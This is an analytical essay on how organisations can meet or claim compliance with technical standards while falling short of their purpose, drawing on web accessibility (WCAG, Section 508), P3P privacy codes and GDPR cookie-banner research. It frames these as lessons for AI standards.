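# The gap between technical standards and what compliant implementers do, and what it means for AI safety standards

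## What does it mean to comply with a technical standard?

A technical standard is a published document that sets out how to build, describe or run something, so that products from different makers work together or reach a known level of quality or safety. Standards exist for the dimensions of shipping containers, the code behind a web page and the way a company manages its processes. Most are voluntary at first and gain force when a legislature refers to them in a law or a large customer writes them into its contracts. This is now happening with artificial intelligence. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers who follow certain European standards will be legally presumed to meet the duties those standards cover.

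An organisation can meet every requirement of a standard, or hold a certificate confirming that it does, and still do much less than the standard's writers hoped. Researchers have measured this gap in web accessibility, cookie banners, web encryption and third-party certification, and people designing AI standards can learn from the results. The gap is easy to misdescribe because "compliance" can mean several largely unrelated things.

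### Who writes standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop standards through technical committees in which each member country's standards body can take part, according to the foreword of their shared vocabulary for the field, *Conformity assessment* (2020). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains the internet's protocols, relies on agreement within its own community, followed by public review and approval by a steering group. Leiba's *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (2017), a short amendment to the IETF's drafting rules, went through this process.

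The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) writes the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main standard for making websites usable by people with disabilities. W3C's *About WCAG Understanding Documents* lists working group members from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM, the US and British governments, universities and the DAISY Consortium, which promotes accessible publishing. It also lists members from Deque Systems and Level Access, which sell accessibility testing. So a fair number of the people drafting the requirements work for organisations that will have to meet them or that earn money from checking them.

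Standards bodies also adopt each other's texts. In October 2025, version 2.2 of W3C's WCAG became an ISO standard, ISO/IEC 40500:2025, which lets more countries adopt it formally, according to W3C's *WCAG 2.2 Approved as an ISO Standard* (2025).

### Requirements and guidance

Nearly every standard contains both normative requirements and guidance. An implementer must meet the normative requirements before claiming to conform. Guidance is advice on implementing the standard well, and an implementer can ignore it and still conform.

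The IETF uses keywords in capital letters to show how binding each part of a standard is. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines them. (An RFC is a document in the IETF's numbered series; this one is RFC 2119.) MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks an item that an implementer may have valid reasons to ignore, but the implementer must understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY marks something truly optional, although software that omits it must still be able to work with software that includes it.

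Compliance with a SHOULD is hard to verify because Bradner's definition requires implementers to weigh the consequences of ignoring it but not to record that they did. An engineer who skips a SHOULD after a week of careful thought can ship the same software as one who never read the paragraph, and an outsider can't tell the two apart. Bradner partly anticipated this. He warned that the effects on security of ignoring a MUST or a SHOULD "may be very subtle" and that most implementers will have missed the discussions that produced the text, so he asked authors to explain what goes wrong when someone ignores these requirements.

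He also told authors to use the keywords sparingly. A MUST belongs only where systems could not otherwise work together or where behaviour could cause harm, and never to impose a favourite method. This keeps standards usable, but it also means that plenty of good advice is deliberately left out of the binding text. Twenty years later, Leiba clarified that the keywords have their special meaning only in capitals, so a lowercase "should" is ordinary English. But a lot of normative text contains no keywords at all, so searching for capital letters won't find every requirement.

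W3C separates the two kinds of text by putting most of the guidance in different documents. The standard itself contains success criteria, which W3C writes in *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2* (2021), then still a draft, as testable statements that do not depend on any particular technology. Each has a level: A, AA or AAA. Around the standard stand several supporting documents, none of them binding, which W3C's *The WCAG 2 Documents* describes. They contain:

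- sufficient techniques, which are worked examples of how to meet a criterion
- advisory techniques, which are further suggestions for improving accessibility
- failures, which are common mistakes that breach a criterion
- supplemental guidance, which goes beyond the criteria altogether

Advisory techniques are optional, but W3C says they "may be the only way that some users can access some types of content", and that much of the supplemental guidance is essential for people with certain impairments, including cognitive and learning disabilities. In an older guide to WCAG 2.0, W3C explained that advisory techniques are not enough to meet a success criterion because either nobody can test them or they provide incomplete support. Every success criterion has to be testable. Whether something is a requirement or advice therefore depends partly on what a tester can check, and a need that is hard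 to test for tends to be covered only by advice, however much it matters to the person who has it.

### Ways of showing conformity

Conformity assessment is any procedure for demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. The ISO/IEC vocabulary has no definition of "conformity", and a note in it expressly leaves "compliance" aside. The forms of conformity assessment differ in who does the demonstrating.

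The simplest is self-declaration, in which a company examines its own product and issues a statement, or conformance claim, that the product meets the standard. This is a first-party assessment, even if a consultant carries out the audit on the company's behalf and under its control. In a second-party assessment, the examiner is a customer or someone else with a user's interest in the result. ISO and IEC include in this category consumer groups and regulators who apply product law to protect the public. Their vocabulary has no word for the statement that results from a second-party assessment, although it has one for every other kind of assessment.

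A third party carries out certification, meaning a body that is independent of the supplier and has no user's interest in the product. ISO publishes standards but does not certify anyone, so a company that calls itself "ISO certified" has a certificate from an outside firm that judged it against an ISO standard. An accreditation body can in turn examine the certifier and vouch for its competence and impartiality. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated became the single international authority on accreditation on 1 January 2026, according to BIPM's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*. Accreditation is not compulsory, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

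A more independent assessor still measures the organisation against the same requirements. Those requirements must exist before the audit begins, and the auditor reports how far the organisation fulfils them. Even a flawless audit by an accredited certifier does not show whether the organisation followed advice, unless someone has first turned that advice into a requirement.

### From purpose to practice

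A standard starts from a purpose. Its writers turn that purpose into requirements, and testers turn the requirements into checks. An organisation then has to keep doing the right thing when nobody is checking. Part of the purpose can be lost at each step, as the example of a picture on a web page shows.

The purpose is that a person who cannot see the picture should still get what it conveys. Blind people commonly use a screen reader, a program that reads a page's text aloud, so the picture needs text attached to it in the page's code. Criterion 1.1.1 requires the picture to have a text alternative that "serves the equivalent purpose". So far, the requirement keeps nearly all of the original purpose. It even allows the right text to depend on the page. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.1.1 Non-text Content (Level A)* explains that the same picture of the globe should have the text "International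 Travel" on a travel site and "International Campuses" on a university's.

The same criterion falls much further short of its purpose in its treatment of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to tell people from programs. W3C accepts that there is no type of CAPTCHA that everyone with a disability can solve. The working group decided against a ban, though one would fit the purpose of WCAG, because it believed that websites would give up WCAG before they gave up CAPTCHAs, which would leave far more disabled people worse off. Sites must instead offer versions that use different senses, such as sight and hearing. Someone who can neither see nor hear may still be locked out of a site that conforms in full. The working group's reasoning is sensible, since a strict rule protects nobody if everyone abandons it, but W3C presents its prediction about websites as a belief, not a finding. W3C (2006)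 had already acknowledged more generally, in a draft of WCAG 2.0, that meeting every criterion at every level would not make content accessible to everyone.

Under *Image has non-empty accessible name*, one of W3C's published test rules, a picture passes if it has any text attached or if its author has marked it as decoration. A picture whose attached text is the word "image" therefore passes, though a blind reader hears "image" and learns nothing about what it shows. The picture still breaches the requirement, because W3C's *Technique F30* lists "image" and "picture" among the placeholders that fail criterion 1.1.1.

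W3C says openly that a fail under the presence rule means the page does not satisfy the criterion, while a pass means only that the criterion "needs further testing". A companion rule, W3C's *Image accessible name is descriptive*, checks whether an image's text alternative serves the same purpose as the image; a W3C logo labelled "ERCIM logo" fails it. A tester who applies both rules can still miss an informative chart wrongly marked as decoration, because the chart passes the presence rule and the companion rule applies only to images that have a text alternative. A pass becomes misleading when a testing tool reports "passed" without W3C's caveat.

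The last step is daily practice. Even if a careful person has written good text for every picture on a site, an editor may upload twenty new ones the next morning. Publishing tools quite commonly fill in the file name when the editor leaves the text blank, according to ACT Rules' *Image filename is accessible name for image*, a test rule that has since been retired. The text for the new pictures may well be "Oct.jpg" or something like it, and it too will pass the presence check. W3C's *Challenges with Accessibility Guidelines Conformance and Testing, and Approaches for Mitigating Them* says the largest sites may have perhaps hundreds or thousands of page updates per second. A test result from March is weak evidence about such a site in April. Conformity assessors partly address this through surveillance, their term for repeating the assessment at intervals so that the original statement stays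 valid.

### Five cases that people confuse

When someone reports that an industry "does not comply" with a standard, any of five situations may lie behind the remark.

| Case | Example on a website | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Open non-compliance | Pictures have no text, and the owner claims nothing | An automated scan |
| False claim | Pictures have no text, and the owner states that the site conforms to WCAG | A scan, read alongside the owner's statement |
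| Passed test, requirement unmet | Every picture has the text "image" | A person who compares the text with the picture |
| Requirement met, guidance ignored | The CAPTCHA comes in two forms, but no member of staff can let a user past it | A comparison with the advisory text, or a complaint from a user |
| Practice ahead of the guidance | The code breaks a rule that has become obsolete | Knowledge of whether the rule still serves its purpose |

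Some cases are hard to classify. A website owner who runs an automated scan, gets no errors and announces that the site conforms may be making a false claim, but in good faith and based on a test result. That is a different problem from a company inventing a certificate, and it needs a different remedy. There is at least a complaints procedure for invented certificates, although ISO says it cannot guarantee a resolution.

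People disagree most about whether anything has gone wrong when an implementer ignores guidance. The CAPTCHA in the table meets the requirement. W3C recommends access to a human who can bypass the puzzle, and urges organisations to go as far beyond the minimum as they can, but the site's owner has broken no rule by ignoring this advice. The owner may also have had a good reason, which the definition of SHOULD allows for. Counting every departure from guidance will therefore overstate the harm, but people who cannot get past the CAPTCHA will be missed if only breached requirements are counted.

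Outdated rules can inflate non-compliance figures when practice has moved ahead of the guidance. Until version 2.2, WCAG had a criterion called Parsing, which dealt with cleanly formed code. W3C dropped it as obsolete in October 2023, according to its *What's New in WCAG 2.2*. A survey shortly before that date would have counted a site that failed only on Parsing as non-compliant, even though W3C was about to remove the criterion.

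In loose conformance, others treat an organisation as compliant although it departs from what the standard or its guidance was meant to achieve. This can happen when an organisation makes false claims, passes tests without meeting the requirement, or ignores guidance. The following sections cover these three cases, along with practice that has moved ahead of the guidance. Open non-compliance, in which people don't follow a standard and don't pretend to, is simpler and often has different causes. Many of the headline figures measure open non-compliance. For example, a scan of a large sample of home pages counts faults whether or not the owners ever said they followed WCAG, so a high fault rate does not by itself show that sites claiming conformance fall short. To find that out, researchers have to start from the sites that make the claim.

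## How accessible are websites that follow, or say they follow, the accessibility guidelines?

The meaning of a claim to follow WCAG depends on how the guidelines are structured. The four principles are that content should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust (browsers and assistive software can interpret it reliably). Thirteen guidelines sit under the principles, and success criteria sit under the guidelines. A tester can pass or fail a page only on the success criteria.

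The levels A, AA and AAA run from basic to demanding. AA and AAA, for example, set different minimums for text contrast, the ratio of brightness between letters and their background. AA requires at least 4.5:1 for ordinary text and 3:1 for large text, while AAA requires 7:1 for ordinary text, according to HTTP Archive, a project that tracks how websites are built. Laws and contracts usually require AA, which means meeting all 55 A and AA criteria in version 2.2. W3C advises against requiring AAA across whole sites because some content can't meet all of it.

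Conformance applies to whole pages. A page that meets 54 of the 55 criteria does not conform at AA, and the owner can't exclude part of a page from the claim. If a process such as buying a train ticket takes several pages, none of them conforms unless they all do. Conformance claims are optional, but one that follows W3C's rules gives a date, the version and level of WCAG, the pages covered and the technologies they rely on. A claim can therefore cover only five pages as they were last March, and a visitor can't learn from it whether the rest of the site conforms.

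Under this all-or-nothing rule, a page that works well for nearly everyone fails if one caption is too pale. A simple failure rate counts that page the same as one that is useless to anyone with a screen reader.

### The million-page scan

WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, has scanned the home pages of the million most popular websites every year since 2019. In 2026 it found an average of 56.1 detectable errors per page, up from 51 a year earlier, according to WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility*. That year, 95.9% of pages had at least one detectable WCAG failure. The figure was 97.8% in 2019 and 94.8% in 2025, according to *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026).

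WebAIM (2025) explained its method in the previous edition. It takes its list of sites from Tranco, a ranking that combines several lists of popular sites, and runs its own checking tool, WAVE, on each home page after the page's scripts have run. It counts a fault as an error only if the fault notably affects users and very probably breaches a level A or AA criterion, so false alarms should be fairly rare. Missed faults are common because no tool can detect every kind, and WebAIM warns that a page without detected errors may still be inaccessible.

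Six types of error made up 96% of everything WebAIM detected in 2026, as they did in 2025.

| Error | What a user may encounter | Share of home pages, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast text | Pale text that is hard to read with weak sight | 79.1% |
| Missing text for images | Silence or a file name instead of a description | 55.5% |
| Missing form labels | A box with no indication of what to type in it | 48.2% |
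| Empty links | A link with no clue where it leads | 45.4% |
| Empty buttons | A button with no clue what it does | 29.6% |
| Missing document language | Speech that follows another language's pronunciation | 15.8% |

None of these is hard to fix, but the share of home pages with low contrast rose to 83.9% in 2026, according to *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (Lancaster and Cutmore, 2026).

The rise in errors since 2025 looks less dramatic over a longer period, because the 2026 results are almost the same as those of 2024, when WebAIM found 56.8 errors per page and failures on 95.9% of pages. Ott suggests that the latest change in the failure rate is normal variation. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a shift of a whole percentage point among a million pages, but turnover in the list of sites might account for some of it. The average home page also grew by about 14%, from 1,257 elements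 in 2025 to 1,437 in 2026, so errors per element fell slightly even though errors per page rose. WebAIM reasonably distrusts that ratio, because a developer can improve it by adding invisible containers without removing any barriers.

Most of these million sites never claimed to conform to WCAG, so the scan mainly records non-compliance by sites that don't claim to comply. Sites with a legal duty to be accessible may do better. In 2025, pages with addresses ending in .gov, which American public bodies use, averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 51 overall. But this gap may also have other causes, such as government sites carrying fewer advertisements than shops and newspapers. WebAIM found more errors on pages with almost any of the popular advertising systems.

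### Public bodies with a legal duty

British law requires most public bodies to make their websites accessible and to publish an accessibility statement listing any known faults. The Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024) covers 1,203 websites that its auditors tested between January 2022 and September 2024. On 52 of these, mostly belonging to larger organisations, they checked a sample of pages against all the A and AA criteria, using assistive software and automated tools. None of the 52 fully complied. The auditors found 14 to 116 issues per site, with an average of 53, counting a repeated fault once per page. They gave the other 1,151 sites a lighter test and found no issues on ten of them.

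The accessibility statements were no better. The auditors found one on 85% of the websites and apps they monitored, but only 8% of statements in the lighter website tests and 4% in the detailed ones met the rules at first. Some left out faults that the auditors then found. Some organisations had copied the government's sample statement without replacing the sample text with their own details. This is a clear example of loose conformance, because they published the required notice without doing the work it is supposed to report.

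Many organisations acted once they had an auditor's report. They fixed 55% of all the issues during the monitoring, and by the end 65% of accessibility statements complied in the lighter tests and 88% in the detailed tests. The Government Digital Service also compared 47 sites that had the lighter test twice, some years apart. Issues per page fell from 3.3 to 2.0, though the service warns that its methods changed between the tests.

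Countries in the European Union monitor their public sector under a similar law, the Web Accessibility Directive. Austria's monitors examined 23 websites in depth in each of three years, and digitalbarrierefrei.at's *In-depth checks websites* reports that none met all 49 WCAG criteria they checked. In both 2023 and 2024, all 23 sites failed the criterion on text alternatives for images. The average number of failed criteria fell from 24 in 2022 to 21 in 2023 and 20 in 2024. The removal of the obsolete Parsing criterion would account for about half a criterion of the last drop, because 48% of the sites failed it in 2023 and the monitors counted every site as meeting it in 2024. A stronger sign of progress is that the share of sites meeting fewer than half of the criteria fell from 39% to 9% in two years.

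Other countries report similar trends. The average compliance rate in Luxembourg's yearly check of 15 to 17 sites rose from 44% in 2021 to 61% in 2024, according to the Luxembourg government's *2024* (2025). The National Disability Authority's *Ireland's Annual Monitoring Report 2025* says scores on Ireland's simplified reviews rose from 46.1% to 55.25% in one year. These scores aren't comparable between countries because the methods differ. Austria, for example, counts a criterion as met when it does not apply, so a site with no videos gets credit for captions.

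Few governments check websites' accessibility claims against test results. The European Commission's *Review of the application of Directive (EU) 2016/2102* (2022) drew on national tests of 10,412 websites. Of the 25 member states that had reported, only five compared the websites' accessibility statements with the test results. The Commission thought the comparison would take little extra effort.

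In 2024, 12% of the accessibility statements collected by Austria's monitors declared full compliance and 65% declared partial compliance, according to digitalbarrierefrei.at's *Evaluation accessibility statements*. The statements came from a wider group of sites and apps than the 23 the monitors examined in depth, so the figures don't prove any particular claim false. But the best of those 23 sites failed 14 criteria, which makes a claim of full compliance hard to believe. *Accessibility Declarations vs. Automated Audit Results*, a study of 24 government websites in six EU countries, notes that even the supervisory bodies in Sweden, Finland and Italy declare only partial conformance for their own sites.

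Legal compliance is also different from accessibility. Under the directive, a website with no accessibility faults still breaks the law if it lacks an accessibility statement. A site that no screen reader can navigate may comply if the owner can show that fixing the fault would be a disproportionate burden, and the statement explains this and points to an alternative. The Commission found that national monitors sometimes confused legal compliance with accessibility.

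### American agencies and their suppliers

Section 508 of the US Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to use accessible technology, and its rules for web content incorporate the Level A and AA criteria of WCAG 2.0. The General Services Administration assesses compliance every year. In the latest assessment, the *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, agencies averaged 1.96 out of 5 for conformance. Fewer than half of their most-used web pages, documents and other items fully conformed, and about half of agencies did not routinely test for accessibility. The U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) concludes that the government still falls short of its legal obligations.

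The score of 1.96 is based on self-reports from 60 agencies. GSA's *Accessibility Conformance Outcomes* found that agencies that test a broad share of their technology tend to report lower conformance than those that test a little. An agency can therefore look better by testing less. GSA treats the results as a rough indication and says that changes in reporting make them hard to compare with earlier years. The previous assessment found that 23% of the most-visited public websites fully conformed, according to Federal News Network's *Five takeaways from GSA's latest Section 508 assessment*.

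Agencies buy much of their technology, and suppliers describe its accessibility on a standard form, the Voluntary Product Accessibility Template (VPAT). For each criterion, the supplier states whether the product supports it fully, partially or not at all. The completed form is called an accessibility conformance report. The supplier is assessing its own product and usually hopes to make a sale, so the report's value depends on whether the buyer checks it.

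Federal agencies often require accessibility in a contract without checking that the supplier delivered it. Fewer than 30% almost always verify that what a supplier delivers conforms to Section 508, GSA found, and nearly half fail to verify whether contracted technology meets the standards, according to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology. Agencies scored 3.44 out of 5 for how they handle accessibility in purchasing, but 2.00 for testing and repair. GSA now urges them to validate suppliers' claims and is building a shared repository of conformance reports. The repository will save agencies from repeating each other's tests, but it will also spread inaccurate reports further if no one checks them first.

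Some companies sell products that promise conformance. One of them, accessiBe, sold a plug-in called accessWidget that was supposed to repair a website automatically. Its advertising promised that any business could meet WCAG and American disability law "in 48 hours for only $490 per year", according to a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) complaint quoted by the law firm Fredrikson. The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged in January 2025 that the product did not make all its users' websites compliant, and that in a number of cases it had failed on basic components, including menus, headings, tables and images. It also alleged that accessiBe had disguised paid articles and reviews as independent opinion.

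accessiBe settled. Under the final order of April 2025 it must pay $1 million, and it may not claim that its automated products can make any website compliant, or keep it so, unless it has evidence, as the FTC announced. A settlement is not a court's finding that the allegations were true. Still, a shop owner who paid $490 and announced that the shop's website met WCAG may well have believed it. Belief was no protection against legal action, either: Fredrikson notes that scores of accessiBe's customers have faced lawsuits over inaccessible websites.

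### What automated checkers can detect

A program can calculate the contrast between two colours and find an image with no text alternative, a form field with no label or a link with nothing in it. WebAIM's six common errors are all of this kind. Programs are much worse at checking meaning. They can flag an image whose text alternative is just "image", and WebAIM found that 13.4% of images with text alternatives had text like this or text that repeated nearby words. But a program would probably accept a fluent description of the wrong picture.

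Some serious barriers appear only when someone tries to use the page. The British auditors use the Tab key to move through each page, checking whether a person without a mouse can reach every link and tell which one is selected. They also enlarge the page to 400% and look for text that has been cut off. Their lighter test found problems with visible focus (the outline that marks the selected item) on 76% of websites, with keyboard use on 64%, and with enlarged layouts on 55%. None of these problems is among the six errors that dominate WebAIM's results, so an owner could fix all six and still have a site that many people cannot operate.

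Estimates of the share of accessibility problems that automated tools detect range from 14% to 57%. Vigo, Brown and Conway (2013), in *Benchmarking Web Accessibility Evaluation Tools*, compared six tools and found that each caught between 14% and 38% of the violations. No tool's checks covered more than half of the success criteria, and the tools that caught more violations also tended to raise more false alarms. Deque (2021), in *The Automated Accessibility Coverage Report*, analysed its clients' audits and put the figure at 57%. Deque sells a leading checker, so it has an interest in a high number. It also counted individual issues, so finding the same contrast fault forty times counts as forty detections. Both figures can be right about what they measure, but neither would justify claiming that a site conforms because an automated scan found no problems.

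### How far human experts agree

People have to judge the rest, and they often disagree. When W3C wrote WCAG 2.0, it considered a criterion reliably testable by people if at least 80% of knowledgeable evaluators would agree on the result. Brajnik, Yesilada and Harper (2010), in *Testability and Validity of WCAG 2.0*, had 22 experts and 27 non-experts evaluate four fairly complex web pages. About half of the criteria fell short of 80% agreement. The experts missed 32% of the true problems, and 20% of the problems they reported were false. The non-experts missed 49%, and 42% of the problems they reported were false.

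*Is Accessibility Conformance an Elusive Property?* (2012), a longer paper by the same three researchers, reported on 25 experienced evaluators, who agreed with each other 70–75% of the time on average. Pooling the findings of two independent evaluators was the best option, but it captured at most 76% of the true problems. The evaluators worked alone on four pages, so a team that discusses its findings might well do better.

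With these error rates, a site that meets every criterion can still fail an audit. If an auditor wrongly fails any given criterion only 2% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, a site that meets all 55 criteria has about a one in three chance of a clean report. This effect may explain some of the near-total failure to reach full compliance in the monitoring figures, but it can't plausibly explain an average of 53 issues per site.

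### Do the criteria cover the problems people have?

Even perfect testing against WCAG would miss barriers that no criterion describes. Power, Freire, Petrie and Swallow (2012), in *Guidelines Are Only Half of the Story*, asked 32 blind people to carry out tasks on 16 websites and recorded 1,383 instances of problems. The WCAG 2.0 success criteria covered only 50.4% of them. In some cases, a website had used a technique that W3C recommends for a problem, and users still had that problem.

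The usual reply is that WCAG was meant as a testable minimum, whose limits W3C has openly acknowledged. I think this is fair to the people who wrote the criteria. Some of the problems the study recorded were probably ordinary bad design, such as confusing navigation, which also bothers sighted users and would be very hard to turn into a pass-or-fail test. WCAG has also gained criteria since 2012. But this doesn't help a blind customer when an organisation treats the minimum as all it has to do, and an organisation has little reason to do more if the law refers only to the criteria.

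It's unclear whether meeting the minimum helps. Power and colleagues found little evidence that people with disabilities had fewer problems on sites that had implemented the guidelines, but this is a weak test because few sites in their sample had done so. The European Commission's survey evidence is more encouraging, with 57% of respondents to its easy-to-read questionnaire saying that government websites had become easier to use over three years. But the pandemic pushed many services online in the same period, so it's hard to attribute the change to the standard.

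The best evidence I know of is an experiment in *Implementing Recommendations From Web Accessibility Guidelines* (Schmutz, Sonderegger and Sauer, 2017). It randomly assigned 55 people with visual impairments and 55 without to one of three websites that differed in how far they conformed to WCAG 2.0. Both groups performed better on the site with higher conformance and rated it more favourably. Random assignment makes it much more likely that conformance itself produced the benefit, at least for these sites and tasks. The experiment did not include people with learning disabilities, and much of the advice that would help them is not in WCAG's criteria.

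## Do cookie banners deliver the consent they record?

Website owners rarely gain from leaving a picture without a text alternative, but many gain from tracking their visitors, because they sell advertising that depends on it. They usually do this with cookies, small pieces of data that a site stores in a visitor's browser and reads back later. First-party cookies belong to the site the visitor has opened and may do no more than store the contents of a shopping basket. Third-party cookies belong to other companies, often advertising firms, whose code runs on many sites and can recognise the same browser on each of them.

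### The codes that got cookies past Internet Explorer

W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002. A site that adopted it described its privacy practices in a file that software could read. The site could also send a compact policy about its cookies, written as a string of three- or four-character codes. TEL meant the company might phone people to sell them things, and NOR meant it kept no data after the visit. P3P required, as a MUST, that sites make these statements in good faith.

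Microsoft gave sites a reason to send the codes. Versions 6, 7 and 8 of its browser, Internet Explorer, used compact policies to decide which cookies to block. At the default setting, the browser handled a third-party cookie in three steps:

1. It looked for a compact policy sent with the cookie. If there was none, it rejected the cookie.
2. If there was one, it searched for combinations of codes that Microsoft considered unsatisfactory, such as those for collecting identifying information without offering a choice.
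3. If it found no such combination, it accepted the cookie.

The browser did not check whether the codes were valid, complete or consistent, so it accepted meaningless words. Amazon's compact policy was AMZN, and Facebook's in 2009 was HONK. A company risked having its cookies blocked if it truthfully listed intrusive practices, but not if it sent gibberish.

In *Token Attempt* (2010), Leon, Cranor and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors on 11,176 of them (34%), including 134 sites certified by the privacy-seal company TRUSTe. The 34% applies only to sites that sent a compact policy. Because six large domains accounted for nearly 40% of the faulty policies, the error rate falls to 24% when counted by domain.

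Internet Explorer would have accepted the cookies that came with 98% of the faulty policies and over 99% of the error-free ones. In practice, the filter blocked little except cookies with no policy.

Many sites had copied their codes. Microsoft's own support site recommended an invalid policy, CAO PSA OUR, to developers whose pages broke because the browser mistook their own content for a third party's. Leon and colleagues found it 2,756 times. They found another policy 4,360 times, which a blog on the publisher O'Reilly's site had recommended because browsers would accept it under any privacy setting. This policy contained no formal errors, so it isn't part of the 34%. But when the researchers examined 30 of the sites using it, they could find no ordinary privacy policy on 15, and none of the policies on the other 15 properly matched the codes. The error count therefore includes some harmless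 typing mistakes and misses many statements that were well formed but untrue.

### What European law requires

P3P was voluntary, but the European Union's ePrivacy Directive requires a site to get a visitor's consent before it stores or reads anything on the visitor's device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, that consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the site must be able to show that the visitor gave it.

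Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, draw out what this means for a banner from the legislation, court decisions and regulators' guidance:

- The visitor has to do something positive, such as clicking a button. Scrolling down the page is not consent.
- Optional boxes must not come already ticked.
- Refusing or withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.
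- The banner has to name the purposes and the organisations that will use the data.
- Optional cookies have to wait until the visitor has agreed.

### How a choice travels from visitor to advertiser

Many site owners get their banner from a consent management platform (CMP), a supplier of ready-made banners that record visitors' choices and pass them on. Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) found in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* that the share of European sites using a CMP rose from 12% in 2018 to 40% in 2024.

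The platform's script should run before anything else on the page. It checks where the visitor is and whether the browser already holds an earlier choice. If there is no earlier choice, the script shows the banner and records the answer. It then releases or holds back the other scripts on the page, such as an advertising network's code, and sends the answer to the advertising companies. But it can hold back a script only if the site's developer has labelled that script with the right category. An unlabelled script runs even if the visitor refused, and the platform's record will still show the refusal.

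The Transparency and Consent Framework (TCF) is a voluntary standard that sets a common format for the visitor's answer. It comes from IAB Europe, the online advertising industry's trade association. The platform encodes the visitor's choices for each purpose and each advertising company as a line of characters called the TC String. Participating companies should read it before they use the visitor's data. Like a P3P code, the string is hard for its recipient to verify.

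Matte, Bielova and Santos found that 12.3% of 1,426 sites sent a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything, according to a summary by Nouwens and colleagues. *Navigating Cookie Consent Violations Across the Globe* (Tang, Bui and Shin, 2025) cites a finding by Kancherla and colleagues that 74% of sites did not tell third parties about a refusal. A visitor's choice also covers only one site. *Intractable Cookie Crumbs* (2025) describes how a tracker can set a cookie on a site where the visitor accepts cookies, and the browser may then send that cookie back to the tracker from a second site where the visitor rejects them.

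Belgium's data protection authority ruled in February 2022 that the TCF breached the GDPR, and fined IAB Europe €250,000. IAB Europe appealed, and the Belgian court referred questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in March 2024 that a TC String is personal data if someone can link it to an identifier such as an IP address. It also held that IAB Europe shares legal responsibility for recording choices in the string, because it sets the rules for doing so, but is not automatically responsible for what advertisers do with the data afterwards. In May 2025 the Brussels Market Court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds, but reached largely the same conclusions and upheld the fine. A body that writes a voluntary standard can therefore be liable under data protection law for how the standard works, even though it runs none of the websites that use it.

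### What banners offer

Nouwens and colleagues wrote a program to examine banners on the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK in September 2019. The program could read banners from the five most common platforms, which it found on 680 sites. The researchers called a banner minimally compliant if it required a positive act of consent, let users refuse everything in no more clicks than it took to accept everything, and had no optional boxes ticked in advance. Only 80 of the 680 sites (11.8%) met all three conditions.

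About a third of the sites (32.5%) treated actions such as scrolling or just visiting as consent, 56.2% ticked optional boxes in advance, and half had no button for rejecting everything. The 11.8% pass rate is a maximum because the program did not check the wording, the colours or whether the site applied the visitor's choice. Quantcast supplied the banners on 73 of the 80 sites that passed, and fewer than 2% of the 401 sites with banners from other suppliers passed.

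Informed consent looks even less realistic. Sites that listed the companies receiving data named a median of 315. Where sites described these companies, reading the descriptions would take about half an hour on average.

The same researchers ran an experiment to see whether these designs change what people choose. They recruited 40 people in the United States, where real consent banners would interfere less, and installed a browser extension that showed them pop-ups during their normal browsing. Each person saw eight designs, four times each. Removing the "reject all" button from the pop-up's first page raised the rate of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Listing purposes or companies on that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Blocking access to the website made no difference to the rate of consent, although people ignored non-blocking pop-ups more often. In 93% of cases, participants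 never went past the pop-up's first page.

Forty people is a small sample, and nearly all were young and university-educated. But each of them answered many pop-ups, and the estimated effect of the missing button is large compared with its margin of error (the range is 15 to 29 points for the blocking version). The effect could well be a different size among Europeans, who have seen thousands of these banners. The result also means that a site that complies by showing a fair banner could lose the consent of more than a fifth of the people who answer.

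Dimova and colleagues studied a longer period using archived copies of 11,364 websites in the 30 countries of the European Economic Area. Their best-known finding is that compliance rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. Compliance here means the share of sites whose banner offered a way to reject as well as accept, on any layer, so a reject button hidden behind "more options" counts. The percentages cover only the 2,479 sites on which they detected a banner throughout the six years.

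The tenfold rise is more reliable than the 30.66% figure. The researchers' tool misses about a third of the banners that lack a reject option, so the true share offering one may be lower. Archived pages also don't always load properly, and in a manual check of 500 sites, the method caught only 53% of the banners a person found. These errors would have to change a lot over time to produce such a large increase.

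### What happens after a visitor refuses

Tang and colleagues tested whether sites respect the choices users make in cookie banners. Their tool, ConsentChk, opens a site's cookie menu, rejects everything it can, reloads the page, visits some other pages on the site and records which cookies the browser sends. They found suitable banners on 1,793 of the world's most popular sites and analysed 1,312 of them. All the sites were in English and used the OneTrust or Cookiebot platform. In October 2024 they ran the test ten times from each of eight places, including Ireland, California and Singapore.

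At least one violation turned up on 96.18% of sites when visited from Ireland and 97.72% when visited from Michigan, with the other places in between. The researchers looked for three kinds of violation. For visits from Ireland:

- 90% of sites used a cookie that did not appear in the banner's list, so the visitor had no chance to refuse it
- 86% used a cookie that the visitor had refused
- 3% listed the same cookie under two categories, one accepted and one refused

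A site fails if a single violating cookie appears in any of ten visits, so a failure rate near 100% is not very surprising. The researchers could reproduce only about nine in ten of the violations they checked by hand, and they caution that what they count as a violation may not break the law. The shares of cookies are more informative. Of the cookies containing personal information, 47% were undeclared and another 43% had been refused, which is too many to be explained by one stray cookie per site.

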